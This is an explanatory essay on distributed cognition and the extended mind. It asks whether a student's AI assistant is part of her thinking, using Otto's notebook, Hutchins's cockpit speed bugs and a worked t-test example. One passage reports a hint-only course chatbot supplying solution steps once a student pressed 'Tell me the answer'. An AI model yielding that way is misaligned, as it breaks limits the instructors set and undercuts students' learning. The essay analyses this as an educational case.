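# Is an AI Assistant Part of a Student's Mind? Distributed Cognition, the Extended Mind and Learning

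## Background: two theories of thinking outside the head

According to two theories, thinking can include things outside the head. The first is distributed cognition, the approach of Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies people and their tools as one system that stores and transforms information. The second is the extended mind thesis, in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers claim that some things outside the body are literally part of a person's mind. Both theories took shape in the 1990s, and their early examples were nautical charts, slide rules and notebooks. The AI assistant is a newer and harder case. It is a conversational system that answers, explains, writes and calculates, and it may store information about its user.

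Lena, an invented second-year psychology student, studies statistics with such an assistant. Since October it has explained the t-test to her, checked her homework and kept a list of the rules she has worked out for choosing between statistical tests. In December her tutor asks which test suits two small, skewed samples. Lena opens the list and answers correctly. Did she know the answer before she looked? Clark and Chalmers asked almost the same question about a man with a notebook.

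### Otto and Inga

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. One of them, Inga, hears about the exhibition from a friend, thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. It seems clear that she believed the museum was there even before she searched her memory, although she wasn't thinking about the address. At any given moment, people aren't thinking about most of what they believe. Philosophers call a belief that stays in memory, ready for use, a standing belief.

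Otto has Alzheimer's disease. He carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks up what he needs. He too hears about the exhibition, finds the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up. They argue that the address in his notebook and his wish to see the exhibition explain his walk in the same way that Inga's remembered address and the same wish explain hers. If information counts as a belief because of the part it plays in guiding action, the notebook entry counts as one even though it is on paper.

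Clark and Chalmers argue that it takes "one step too many" to say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and comes to believe something about the museum when he reads it. Inga could just as well be described as believing only that the address is in her memory. Nobody describes her that way, because she relies on her memory all the time and the extra step explains nothing. Otto relies on his notebook in the same way, so mentioning it in every explanation of what he does would be redundant. The argument depends heavily on his habits, and Clark and Chalmers say they would be much less ready to credit a standing belief to someone who consulted a guidebook once. They list four features of Otto's use of the notebook, the coupling conditions, that make his case a clear one.

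Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks there. On their account, the two men have different beliefs about where the museum is, although nothing inside their heads differs.

Clark and Chalmers decline to argue about whether the ordinary meaning of "belief" covers Otto, which an opponent could deny. They say the word *ought* to cover him, because the wider notion is more unified and more useful in explanation. Their thesis is therefore partly a proposal about how to sort cases, and the proposal is only as good as the explanations it yields. The two philosophers were not equally convinced of the thesis, and they explain in a footnote that their names are listed in order of degree of belief in it.

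Otto's case concerns beliefs, which are states. Earlier in the same paper, Clark and Chalmers argue for a claim about processes, such as long multiplication with pen and paper. They rely on what philosophers now call the parity principle: if an outside process would count as thinking had it happened in the head, it counts as part of the thinking. Lena's case may involve both states and processes. When the assistant works out a standard deviation in the middle of a homework problem, the calculation might be part of her reasoning. Her saved list of rules might count as something she believes. The assistant might qualify in one of these respects but not the other.

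### The navigation team

Hutchins developed his theory by studying navigation in the US Navy. In November 1980 he was aboard a ship to study what the operators of its steam plant knew, but a visit to the bridge got him interested in the navigation team's work, and he later went back to sea to study it. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) treats the whole team and its instruments as one cognitive system, meaning the set of parts that together carry out a task such as remembering, calculating or reasoning. To establish where the ship is, the team passes information between instruments, speech, written records and the chart, changing its form along the way. Hutchins counts this process as computation, whether a given step happens inside or outside someone's head.

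Hutchins's main claim is that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from the properties of their members. These depend largely on how the group divides the work and who talks to whom. Similarly, he describes the abilities of a person with a tool as radically different from those of the person alone. But he warns that two heads are not always better than one. When he simulated groups of communicating networks on a computer, he found that more communication was not always an improvement.

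Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, uses a more familiar example, a queue, to show how a group can remember. People who want service stand in a line, which records the order in which they arrived. Each person needs to know only whom they are standing behind, so nobody has to remember the full order. Customers drop out of the record when they leave. The memory belongs to the arrangement of people rather than to any one of them.

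In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) later proposed the approach as a foundation for research on people and computers. Drawing on studies of ships' bridges and airline cockpits, they observed that cognitive work can spread across the members of a group, between a person and the materials at hand, or over time, when the products of earlier work change what happens later. Lena's list is an example of work spread over time. She and the assistant built it over the autumn, and by December it had turned a hard question about statistical tests into an easy one about where to look.

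### How the theories differ

The extended mind thesis is about what belongs to one person's mind, while distributed cognition is about how a whole system gets its work done. A researcher can fully explain how the system does its work without attributing the result to anyone. People often treat the two theories as one because they overlap so much, and Clark and Chalmers cite Hutchins's work in support of theirs.

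Hutchins distinguishes extended from distributed cognition in two ways. First, he writes that extended cognition is a *kind* of cognition. The mind sometimes extends beyond the brain and sometimes does not, so each case needs its own argument. Distributed cognition is a way of looking at all cognition, including thinking within a single brain, which arises from interactions among many neurons. Second, he points out that the extended mind thesis assumes a centre, the organism or its brain, from which the mind extends. Distributed cognition assumes no centre. Researchers draw a system's boundaries according to where information flows densely and where the flow thins out, and they may find one centre, several or none.

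Whatever researchers put inside the boundary to study or judge is their unit of analysis. In Lena's case, it could be Lena alone or Lena with her tools. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues, 2018), a survey of such theories, says that distributed cognition and the extended mind differ in their level of analysis. It describes both as guides to where researchers should look, too abstract to predict anything by themselves.

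The two theories place very different burdens of proof on anyone judging a student's work. Hutchins says that no experiment could prove or disprove the distributed perspective, because it makes no empirical claims. It is therefore easy to show that Lena and her assistant form a distributed cognitive system, but this proves little, since Lena and her textbook form one too. The claim that the assistant is part of Lena's mind is much stronger, and it can be false. A teacher who concludes that the work was Lena's because it was distributed has skipped the argument that Clark and Chalmers thought they had to make for Otto.

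The main rival to the extended mind thesis is the embedded view, which holds that tools affect and support thinking but are not part of it. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, describes it as the view that cognitive processes depend very heavily, and in unexpected ways, on props outside the body. For example, someone who wants to speak to the only other person in a room needs no detailed inner picture of the room, because they can just look for signs of life. The surroundings reduce the amount of thinking needed, but the thinking still happens in the head. Rupert prefers this view on grounds of conservatism, because if both views explain the evidence equally well, the sensible choice is the one that overturns less. He also warns against assuming that whatever helps explain something is part of it. A historian cannot fully understand Germany's invasion of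 Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. In the same way, Lena's assistant could have completely changed how she studies without being part of her mind.

### Students and their assistants in late 2026

Otto's notebook held only what he had put into it, whereas an AI assistant of late 2026 can explain a concept to a student, simplify the explanation, draft and rewrite text, solve problems, write code and run calculations. Many assistants store past conversations and draw on them later, and some act unprompted, for instance by preparing a revision quiz before a test that the student mentioned weeks ago. *Human-Centered AI Metacognition* (2026) contrasts such systems with earlier digital tools, which mainly retrieved and processed information, and describes AI as shifting from an external tool towards a resource that takes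 an active part in thinking. This describes what the systems do, but it is disputed whether doing it makes them part of anyone's mind.

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the United Kingdom in December 2025. It found that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. The most common use was to have concepts explained (61%), while 12% had put AI-generated text directly into work they submitted. In the United States, Dartmouth (2026) surveyed a national sample of 1,003 college students in September 2026 and also found that 61% used AI to explain difficult concepts. About half (52%) said that working back and forth with AI produced better results than they or the AI would produce alone. Their view is a version of Hutchins's claim about people and tools, but the survey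 did not measure their performance.

Self-reports of this kind probably understate the less respectable uses. In the Dartmouth survey, 11% of the American students said they used AI to find answers to problem sets, but 49% thought their peers did. Some students may wrongly suspect their peers, and some may not admit their own use, but the survey cannot show how much each contributes to the gap.

### Why a teacher needs to know

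The classification first affects what counts as learning. Suppose Lena can choose and run the right test when the assistant is open but not when it is closed. If the assistant is part of her mind, she has arguably learned to do the test. On the embedded view, she has learned to get it done with the assistant's help, which may be worth something but is a different achievement. Her finished homework looks the same either way. Umar (2026) argues in *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* that the quality of able pupils' work does not show who framed the problem, selected the evidence or constructed the reasoning.

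Cheating often means passing off someone else's thinking as one's own. A student who hands in a friend's answer does this, but a student who consults her own memory does not, and on Clark and Chalmers's view neither does Otto when he consults his notebook. Where an AI assistant falls between the notebook and the friend therefore matters in practice, and students already feel the uncertainty. Stephenson and Armstrong found that the risk of being accused of cheating was among the reasons students most often gave for using AI less. Teachers can forbid a tool without any theory of the mind, and breaking a clear rule is misconduct whatever the tool is, but the theories matter more when someone has to decide what the rule should be.

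The problem is sharpest in examinations. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may in some cases have the same moral significance as interfering with their person. If that held for Lena, taking away her assistant in an examination would be closer to impairing her memory than to confiscating a crib sheet. If the assistant is only an aid, taking it away looks more like an ordinary condition of the test, and letting some students keep theirs could be unfair. Outside the examination hall, 70% of the American students in the Dartmouth survey said that AI had made take-home work unfair.

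Still, neither theory settles whether an examiner should allow an AI assistant. Clark and Chalmers concede that the brain and body make up a portable set of abilities that is "of interest in its own right", so even someone who believes in extended minds could have good reason to test Lena without her assistant. And someone who holds the embedded view can allow an aid in the examination room, as examiners have long done with calculators. Cambridge Assessment's *How to address cognitive offloading in assessment* bases the decision on what the examiner is trying to measure. Using AI is probably inappropriate if it can take over the whole skill, but the examiner should probably allow it if it removes only routine work and lets students show more of what they can do.

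## Tracing how a student and an assistant do a task together

To judge whether an assistant has taken over a skill, a teacher needs to know who did which part of the work. A teacher can find this out with the method Hutchins demonstrates in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), where he follows a few numbers through the cockpit of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 airliner as it comes in to land.

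Hutchins takes the whole cockpit as his unit of analysis. Psychologists who study one person's thinking have to infer what happens inside the head, but much of what happens inside a cockpit can be seen or heard, because the numbers appear on displays and cards and the pilots say them aloud. He first asks what forms the information takes in the cockpit and who or what turns each form into the next. He then asks what remains for the pilots to do in their heads.

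By this time Hutchins had observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit and held a commercial pilot's certificate. His account is nevertheless stylised. It follows an airline's operations manual because he thought examples from real flights would contain too much technical detail for readers who are not pilots. It explains what the standard procedure accomplishes but gives no figures on how well crews carry it out.

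Hollan and colleagues later stated the two principles behind the method. The first is that a cognitive process includes whatever plays a working part in it, wherever that part is. The second is that different kinds of mechanism can take part, so sliding a marker along a dial or reading a number aloud can be a step in remembering, just as recalling the number can.

### The landing speeds of an MD-80

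An airliner's wings are designed for fast flight and produce too little lift at low speeds. To slow down safely, the crew extends slats and flaps, movable panels on the front and rear edges of the wings. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, below which the plane comes too close to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Extending the panels early would keep the plane well clear of a stall, but fast air puts a heavy load on them, so the procedure in the manual is to wait until the speed is near the minimum. The crew therefore needs to know the right speeds at the right moments, and those speeds depend on the plane's weight.

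About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is still light, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display. In Hutchins's example, it is 121,600 pounds. The pilot then opens a booklet of speed cards to the one for 122,000 pounds; the cards usually go up in steps of 2,000. The card lists a minimum speed of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted and 177 knots with only the slats extended. The minimum falls to 155, 152, 142 and 137 knots as the flaps extend to 11, 15, 28 and 40 degrees. The card also gives the landing speed, which is 132 knots with the flaps at 28 degrees or 128 knots with the flaps at 40.

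The pilot has found the right speeds without anyone in the cockpit calculating anything. Each card lists a weight and the speeds for that weight, so the pilot only had to choose the card with the matching weight.

The pilot puts the open card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the other pilot repeats them. Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, around the rim of their own airspeed dial. In Hutchins's illustration, four markers are set at 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. Ten to fifteen minutes later, the plane slows and the needle moves towards the marker at 227. The pilot who is flying calls out the name of the next wing setting, and the other moves the flap handle to that label. The information started as a weight on a display, then took the form of a card, spoken numbers, a row of positions on a dial, a spoken name and finally the position of a handle.

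Hutchins disagrees with the usual description of the markers as memory aids. Without markers, a pilot would have to remember a speed, read the needle against the scale and compare the two numbers, whereas a pilot with markers only has to judge whether the needle is near one. The task therefore requires less memory, but the pilot's memory is no better than before. Hutchins concludes that the markers belong to "the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds". The pilots still have to know which wing setting goes with which marker, since the dial does not show this.

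Another marker, which pilots call the salmon bug after its colour, shows the target speed on the final approach. The pilot who is not flying must speak up if the plane's speed is more than five knots from that target. The base of the marker is about ten knots wide on that part of the scale, so the pilot can look at whether the needle is pointing at it instead of subtracting one speed from the other. The engineers had chosen the width for a different reason, to make the marker easy to find without hiding more than one large tick on the scale.

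Designers can easily make such uses impossible without knowing about them. Hollan and colleagues report that pilots rarely think of their speed as a number and instead rely on the needle's position. When manufacturers replaced the round dial with a digital tape, the tape still displayed the airspeed but lacked the features that pilots had been using. Someone therefore has to watch what people do with a tool, even when its purpose is known, and this applies equally to software sold as a tutor.

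### How the crew catches mistakes

By the time the markers are in place, the speeds are on the card, on two dials and perhaps in both pilots' memories. Hutchins calls the cockpit a "surprisingly redundant system", which gives the crew many chances to notice a mistake. When one pilot repeats the speeds, the other can hear whether they are right. On the final approach, each pilot checks their markers against the other pilot's and the card, and confirms aloud that they match. When one pilot calls for a new wing setting, the other can check that it suits the current speed before moving the handle. Hutchins thinks airlines probably divided the work this way so that the pilot flying could keep both hands on the controls, and that the extra check was a side effect.

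These checks catch different mistakes. If a pilot misreads 152 as 125 and sets a marker there, the card and the other dial will both still show 152. But if the pilot opened the booklet at the wrong card, all the copies will match and be wrong. To catch this mistake, the crew has to compare the speeds with a separate source, such as the weight display a few inches above the card or their own sense of what speeds are normal for a plane of that weight.

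Hutchins expects crews to check more or less thoroughly depending on how much time they have and whether they think things are going well. He does not measure how many errors they catch.

### Lena's plant data

Lena's homework, which is invented along with all its figures, concerns two groups of 20 plants. Their mean heights are 14.2 and 12.9 cm, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the heights vary, is 2.0 cm in each group. The exercise asks whether the data are evidence of a real difference in mean height. The usual tool is a t-test for two independent groups, which divides the difference between the means by its standard error, an estimate of how much that difference would vary from sample to sample. With the formula in the online text *Independent Two-Sample Analysis*, the calculation is:

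t = (14.2 − 12.9) / (2.0 × √(1/20 + 1/20)) = 1.3 / 0.632 ≈ 2.06

The test has 20 + 20 − 2 = 38 degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.047. If there were no real difference in mean height, samples of this size would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, a little under 5% of the time. Lena can report evidence of a difference by the usual 0.05 standard.

The information takes six forms during the task: the exercise sheet, the name of a test, a formula with the numbers filled in, a value of t, a value of p and a sentence in plain English. What Lena asks the assistant to do determines how much of the work of turning each form into the next she does herself.

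| Step | She asks for the answer | She asks for a check of her work | She asks for hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the problem | Lena copies in the exercise | Lena copies in the exercise and her working | Lena copies in the exercise |
| Choose the test | Assistant | Lena, then the assistant reviews her choice | Lena, after a question about how the groups are related |
| Fill in the formula | Assistant | Lena, then the assistant reviews it | Lena, perhaps after a reminder about the standard error |
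| Find t and p | Assistant | Lena with a calculator and table, then the assistant recalculates | Lena with a calculator and table |
| State the conclusion | Assistant | Lena, then the assistant reviews it | Lena |
| Work left for Lena | Copying, and deciding whether to accept the reply | The whole solution, then judging and using the corrections | The whole solution, with help in finding each step |

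When Lena asks for the answer, her task changes even more than the pilots' task did. A pilot judging the distance between a needle and a marker still has to know what the marker means and what to do when the needle reaches it. Lena can paste in the exercise and copy out the conclusion without knowing what a standard deviation is. Hollan and colleagues note that the mental processes needed to operate a tool differ from the computations people perform by operating it. Here the computation is a t-test, but Lena may do little more than copy.

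The assistant also chooses between two versions of the t-test, perhaps without telling Lena. Only the pooled version assumes that the two populations vary equally. MacEwan University's *Two-Sample t Test and t Interval Based on Two Independent Samples* recommends the non-pooled version unless there is good reason to think that the variation is equal. Both versions give the same result for Lena's data because her groups have the same size and the same standard deviation. The choice might matter with next week's data, and a student who has only seen the answer won't know that there was one.

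Now suppose she does the exercise herself and asks the assistant to check it. She mistakenly uses the standard error of one group's mean (2.0 / √20 = 0.447) instead of the standard error of the difference, and gets a t of 2.91 and a p of about 0.006. Since this p is also below 0.05, she writes the same final sentence as a student who got everything right. A tutor who read only that sentence would miss the mistake, but an assistant that goes through her working can find it. If the assistant only points to the faulty line, she has to work out why the variation in both groups matters, whereas if it rewrites the line, she only has to copy it.

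A student can get answers even from an assistant that is set up to give hints. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) describes a university course on mathematical proof whose chatbot was instructed to avoid giving final answers or complete steps. One student, looking for an answer, brought it a divisibility problem, and it began with guiding questions. The student replied "I don't know, tell me", and the chatbot supplied a step. When the student then wrote "Tell me the answer", it supplied the next step but still asked for an explanation of why the step worked. The chatbot's first reply would place this conversation in the hints column of the table, but its later replies supplied steps which that column leaves to the student, so the trace has to follow each message.

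All three kinds of request are common. In *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning*, Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026) recorded 112 German pupils aged 14 and 15 as they practised mathematics with an AI tutor. Of the pupils' requests, 28% were for help with a procedure, 26% for an explanation of a concept, 24% for an answer and 22% to check an answer or a piece of reasoning. Over the sessions, requests shifted towards getting and checking answers or reasoning. *Analysis of Types of Inquiries in Student-AI Interaction* (2026) covers two programming classes. Direct requests for the assistant to do something rose from 41 of 432 prompts in the first class to 52 of 398 in the second, while requests to confirm that something was correct fell from 88 to 66.

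A tutor who can see the chat log has better evidence of how students use the assistant than asking them would give. When Abdelghani and colleagues asked the pupils beforehand what kind of help they wanted, the answers matched their later requests barely more often than chance would predict. Hollan and colleagues foresaw in 2000 that automatic records of people's interactions with computers would become an important source of data, and a chat log is one such record. But the log leaves out whatever Lena does on paper, and it can't show whether she reads a reply or skips to the last line.

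### Where the cockpit's checks are missing

If Lena asks for the answer, the reply may contain the name of a test, a formula, values of t and p and a conclusion. These all come from one source, although they look like the cockpit's redundant copies. Suppose the assistant treats 2.0, the standard deviation of each group, as the standard error of each group's mean. It will get a t of 0.46 and a p of about 0.65, and it will conclude that there is no good evidence of a difference. The mistake is like opening the booklet at the wrong card, because each line will still follow from the one before.

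The exercise sheet serves the same purpose as the weight display, since Lena can compare it with the reply. She would probably notice if the assistant had copied 14.2 as 12.4. But to notice the confusion about 2.0, she has to know the difference between a standard deviation and a standard error. The two pilots have had similar training, so each can judge what the other does. Lena may have turned to the assistant because she couldn't do the exercise. If so, she will have trouble judging the result.

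Asking the assistant again is less of a check than it seems. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed tests in which models answered the same difficult questions 50 times each. On graduate-level science questions where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. A different assistant is a better check, but not a fully independent one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Both studies used older models than the best ones of late 2026, and Lena's exercise is far easier than Ding's questions, so these figures are a poor guide to how often her assistant would be wrong.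 They do show that agreement between answers is weaker evidence than it looks when the answers come from the same source or from similar ones.

When Lena does the exercise first, she has her own result to compare with the assistant's. Her 2.91 differs from its 2.06, which gives her a reason to look again. This is the closest her homework comes to the pilots' comparison of their dials, but it only works if she can settle the disagreement. In another conversation that Chen and colleagues reproduce, a student explained a method for counting hands of cards. The method left out some valid hands, but the chatbot, which ran on a model from 2024, said the problem was that it counted some hands more than once. Pilots whose markers disagree can go back to the card. This student already had the accepted answer and wanted to know why the method had failed, but had nothing in the conversation to check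 the chatbot's explanation against.

Lena can restore some of the missing checks. The standard error is a little over 0.6 and the difference between the means is 1.3, so t should be slightly more than 2. This estimate takes a few seconds and shows that both 0.46 and 2.91 are wrong. It replaces an exact calculation with a quick judgement, as the salmon bug does for pilots, but Lena has to understand the formula to make it. She could also check the result with a statistics program. An assistant that does its calculations in code is less likely to make arithmetic errors, but it still chooses the test itself.

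Students don't seem to check an assistant's output often. In *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (2026), monitoring was the least common move students made with these systems, even though the difficulties they reported most were incorrect and generic output. The study suggests that courses should help students check output against other sources.

The chat window may make checking harder because earlier messages scroll out of sight, whereas the pilots' markers stay in place until the plane has landed. In *The Keyhole Effect*, Reddy (2026) draws on Hutchins to argue that this scrolling makes chat a poor medium for data analysis. In Reddy's model, people are overloaded when they need more items than they can see plus the four or so they can hold in mind. Someone who needs eight items and sees one is three over the limit. These numbers are illustrative,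 and Reddy has not tested the model. The model hardly applies to Lena's exercise, which fits into a single reply, but it could matter in a project that runs to dozens of messages.

### Does the cockpit really remember?

Hutchins says that the cockpit remembers its speeds. In *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, the philosopher Olle Blomberg thinks that such statements assume too much about socio-technical systems, meaning organised groups of people and their tools. He does not dispute that information moves through a flight crew or a navigation team and changes form on the way, or that this may count as computation. But he asks why anyone should call the process cognition and assign it to cognitive science, when the social sciences already study organisations.

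One possible answer is Hutchins's own rule that a system ends where the flow of information decreases. Blomberg replies that the navigation team fails this test, because some members report to the others by telephone, which carries little information even though the line is in the middle of the supposed system. Lena and her assistant would probably fail too, since they communicate only through typed messages. Blomberg concludes that the approach, if meant as a theory of human cognition, needs the further claim that a socio-technical system is a kind of agent, with its own memory and perceptions. Many people would find that hard to believe. It seems more natural to say that the crew member who plots the ship's position knows where the ship is, and that neither the chart nor the team as a whole knows anything.

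Defenders can reply that the method only describes how information flows, which fits Hutchins's later description of distributed cognition as a way of looking. Blomberg discusses two other modest readings. Mark Perry treats distributed cognition as a tool for analysing systems, whose boundaries the analyst draws to suit the analysis. Ronald Giere would call a system cognitive if it produces knowledge, but he would not say that it believes or remembers anything.

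The reply is doubtful as an account of what Hutchins meant in the 1990s. Blomberg points out that Hutchins, in *Cognition in the Wild*, denied that words such as "remembering" were mere metaphors when applied to whole systems. But the reply does succeed as a defence of the method. Blomberg sees no problem in tracing representations to understand a particular workplace and the part that information technology plays in it, and a tutor's interest in Lena's homework is much the same. In *Conceptions of Cognition for Cognitive Engineering* (2011), he also asks what practical significance there is in describing whole systems as cognitive. The description has none for the table of Lena's homework, since every entry stays the same whether or not she and the assistant together count as something that thinks.

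### What the pilots and Lena take away

Hutchins can say exactly where the speeds are represented in the cockpit, but not how well the pilots remember them. Reading the card, saying the numbers and setting the markers all give the pilots opportunities to memorise the speeds, and he suspects that they do to some extent. But without further evidence, he writes, "we cannot know the duration or quality of these memories". This uncertainty hardly matters for a safe landing, as long as the markers are in the right place.

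It matters a great deal to Lena's tutor, because the homework was meant to teach her something. If she asked for the answer, she may have copied it and forgotten it, or studied the reply until she could do the next exercise alone. If she did the calculation herself, she may have understood it, or followed a worked example line by line with different numbers. The tutor can't tell from the finished homework either. In the course that Chen and colleagues studied, early access to the AI tools raised homework scores but brought no detectable gain in the next exam. A complete trace would show who chose the statistical test and who calculated t, but not whether Lena could later do either alone.

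## Testing whether the assistant's work would count as thinking in the head

The trace of Lena's homework lists the steps her assistant carried out, such as choosing the t-test and finding p. To judge whether any of those steps were part of her thinking, a teacher needs a test that doesn't depend on where they happened. Clark and Chalmers offer one, the parity principle, which they develop from a puzzle about rotating shapes.

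### Rotating a shape by head, button or implant

Clark and Chalmers imagine three people who must judge whether flat shapes on a computer screen would fit into sockets, which requires turning each shape until it lines up. The first can only turn the shape in her mind. The second can do that or press a button that turns it on the screen, which is faster. The third lives in the distant future and has a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does, though she can still turn them in her mind without it.

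Rotation by implant seems to count as thinking just as much as ordinary mental rotation does. Rotation by button has the same computational structure as rotation by implant, but a person and a computer share the work. So anyone who counts the implant's rotation as thinking needs a reason to exclude the button's. They can't simply point out that the computer is outside the skull, because whether that boundary matters is the question in dispute. Clark and Chalmers find no other difference and conclude that all three cases are similar.

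They then generalise. Suppose that, while someone works on a task, part of the world functions as a process that we would have "no hesitation in recognizing" as cognitive if it took place inside the head. They claim that this part of the world is part of the cognitive process. Passing this test is sufficient but not necessary, so something that fails it might still be part of a person's thinking on other grounds. The words "no hesitation" also mean that a doubtful case does not pass.

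The argument depends on counting the implant's rotation as thinking, which a sceptic can deny. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* objects that an internalist, who thinks that minds stay inside the head, can propose a rival parity principle. For example, an internalist might start from the button, judge that the computer's rotation is not thinking, and infer that it would still not be thinking if the same machinery were moved under the skull. Both sides would then be treating location as irrelevant. The paper argues that we would have to decide whether the mind extends before we could choose between the two principles.

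The philosopher Brie Gertler reasons similarly about Otto in *The Narrow Mind*. She grants that if the beliefs stored in his brain are part of his mind, so is his notebook, but concludes that, strictly speaking, neither is, because only conscious states are. Although this view is consistent, it has a serious drawback, since it excludes standing beliefs, which make up most of what Lena knows about statistics. The parity principle rules out location as a reason for treating two processes differently, but it does not by itself show that both are thinking rather than neither.

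### Why Tetris players turn shapes so often

The rotation cases have a real counterpart in the video game Tetris, in which the player tries to pack falling shapes into complete rows. One keystroke turns a shape by 90 degrees. Clark and Chalmers cite timings of about 200 milliseconds to select the button and about 100 for the turn, compared with about 1,000 to make the same turn mentally. The button therefore saves roughly 700 milliseconds, during which a shape at medium speed falls four or five squares.

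The timings come from *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994), which puts the fastest physical turn at about 100 milliseconds and estimates that the mental one takes 800 to 1,200. That estimate rests on pilot data from only three players, who judged whether pairs of shapes were the same or mirror images. Kirsh and Maglio say that mentally turning a shape a second time may be quicker than the first, but they still expect pressing the button to be much faster.

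Their better evidence is how often players turn the shapes. Shapes appear in a random orientation, so one with four possible orientations should need an average of 1.5 turns to reach its final position, but players turned such shapes more than that. They occasionally turned a shape within 100 milliseconds, before it was fully visible and before they could have had much idea where to put it. Turning a half-hidden shape reveals the rest of it 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting does. Players were more likely to do this when neither the visible part nor the column it appeared in was enough to identify the shape, yet none of the players interviewed had noticed that shapes start in different columns.

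Kirsh and Maglio call such a move an epistemic action, meaning a physical action whose main function is to improve thinking by reducing the memory it takes, the number of steps or the chance of error. A pragmatic action brings someone physically closer to a goal. One keystroke can do both, and Kirsh and Maglio admit that it is often hard to prove which purpose a player had. Skilled players use epistemic actions too. In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh found that as people got better at Tetris, they made a larger share of moves that they later undid, even though they also got faster.

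The timings explain why players use the button, but none of this shows that the button is part of a player's mind. Kirsh and Maglio define epistemic actions as ones that make *mental* computation easier, and a supporter of the embedded view could accept that definition as it stands. The claim that the button's work is part of the player's thinking still depends on the argument about the implant.

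The distinction is still useful for reading Lena's chat log. If she asks for a plot of both groups of plants to see how much they overlap, her action is epistemic, since she won't hand in the plot and only wants it to make her next judgement easier. If she asks for a finished conclusion to paste into her homework, her action is pragmatic. Clark and Chalmers built their case on epistemic actions, but the principle they drew from it isn't limited to such actions, because it concerns what the outside process does, not why someone started it.

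### Turning the principle into a procedure

To apply the principle to an assistant, a teacher can work through four steps:

1. Name the process by what goes in and what comes out.
2. Imagine the same process in the student's head.
3. Ask whether anyone would hesitate to call it thinking.
4. If nobody would, ignore the location and call it thinking where it actually happens.

The result depends on how the teacher describes the process. "Doing Lena's homework" covers too many processes to judge at once. "Switching transistors on and off" is too detailed, and nobody would recognise thinking in an equally detailed description of brain cells either. "Finding t from two means, a standard deviation and the group sizes" is about the right level of detail.

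The imagined move into the head must also leave the process unchanged. *In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (Wheeler, 2010) describes the move as a purely spatial shift across the boundary of the skin. It would be a mistake to imagine Lena doing the calculation in her usual way, with pauses and forgotten digits, and then object that the assistant works differently.

### Four jobs Lena might hand over

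Suppose Lena has the assistant store the formula for the standard error of a difference between two means and give it to her whenever she asks. If she kept the formula in her head and could recall it as easily, we would call that remembering.

She also has the assistant compute t. It divides 1.3 by 0.632 and gets 2.06, which would be mental arithmetic if she did it in her head. This is close to Clark and Chalmers's example of long multiplication on paper, and Gertler takes their argument to cover a calculator that someone always carries and consistently uses.

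Next, Lena asks what a p of 0.047 means, and the assistant explains it in everyday words. A student who silently worked from the definition of p to the same explanation would be reasoning. Imagining this work in Lena's head is slightly odd, because an explanation is usually for someone who does not yet understand. We have to imagine her explaining it to herself. She would still have to take the explanation in, which is a separate process that the assistant has not done for her.

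Finally, the assistant writes the conclusion. It compares p with 0.05, decides that the data are evidence of a difference and puts this into plain English. A student who did this in their head would be making a judgement and then composing a sentence, and both count as thinking.

All four jobs clearly pass the test, and it is hard to think of anything a student would want from an assistant that would fail it. Even the calculation that gave a t of 0.46 by confusing a standard deviation with a standard error would pass, because a student who made that mistake in her head would still be thinking. Since nearly everything passes, the test is of little help in deciding what to allow in homework.

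### Whose thinking is it, and has she learned anything?

Suppose a friend on Lena's course computes t for her. The process already takes place in a head and is clearly thinking, but the thinking is the friend's. The procedure leaves out this possibility because imagining a process "in the head" means imagining it in Lena's head. This assumes from the start that the process is hers, so a teacher can't use the procedure to find out whether it was.

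Gertler gives an example in which a notebook clearly passes the test, but it is still uncertain whose mind it belongs to. Otto has an identical twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. They share one notebook, trust each other's entries as much as their own and can't tell who wrote what. If playing the part of a memory makes an entry Otto's belief, it also makes it Ingo's, and the two minds overlap. Gertler finds this deeply troubling, because people are supposed to have a kind of access to their own minds that nobody else has. Clark and Chalmers are less troubled, and allow that one member of a very close couple could store the other's beliefs. Students who share an assistant and its saved notes are in much the same position as the twins.

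In another of Gertler's examples, an evil demon controls the conscious beliefs of a woman called Elsa. Gertler argues that Clark and Chalmers would have to count the demon as part of Elsa's mind. Yet if Elsa wondered whether a demon was controlling her thoughts, she would surely be wondering about something outside herself. Lena's assistant can also supply a belief that she did nothing to form.

Clark and Chalmers supplement parity with the coupling conditions, which tie the notebook to Otto through his habits and his trust in it. Rupert goes further in *Extended cognition and the priority of cognitive systems* (2010), concluding that the parity principle does not by itself distinguish what is cognitive from what is not, and that philosophers must look for another criterion.

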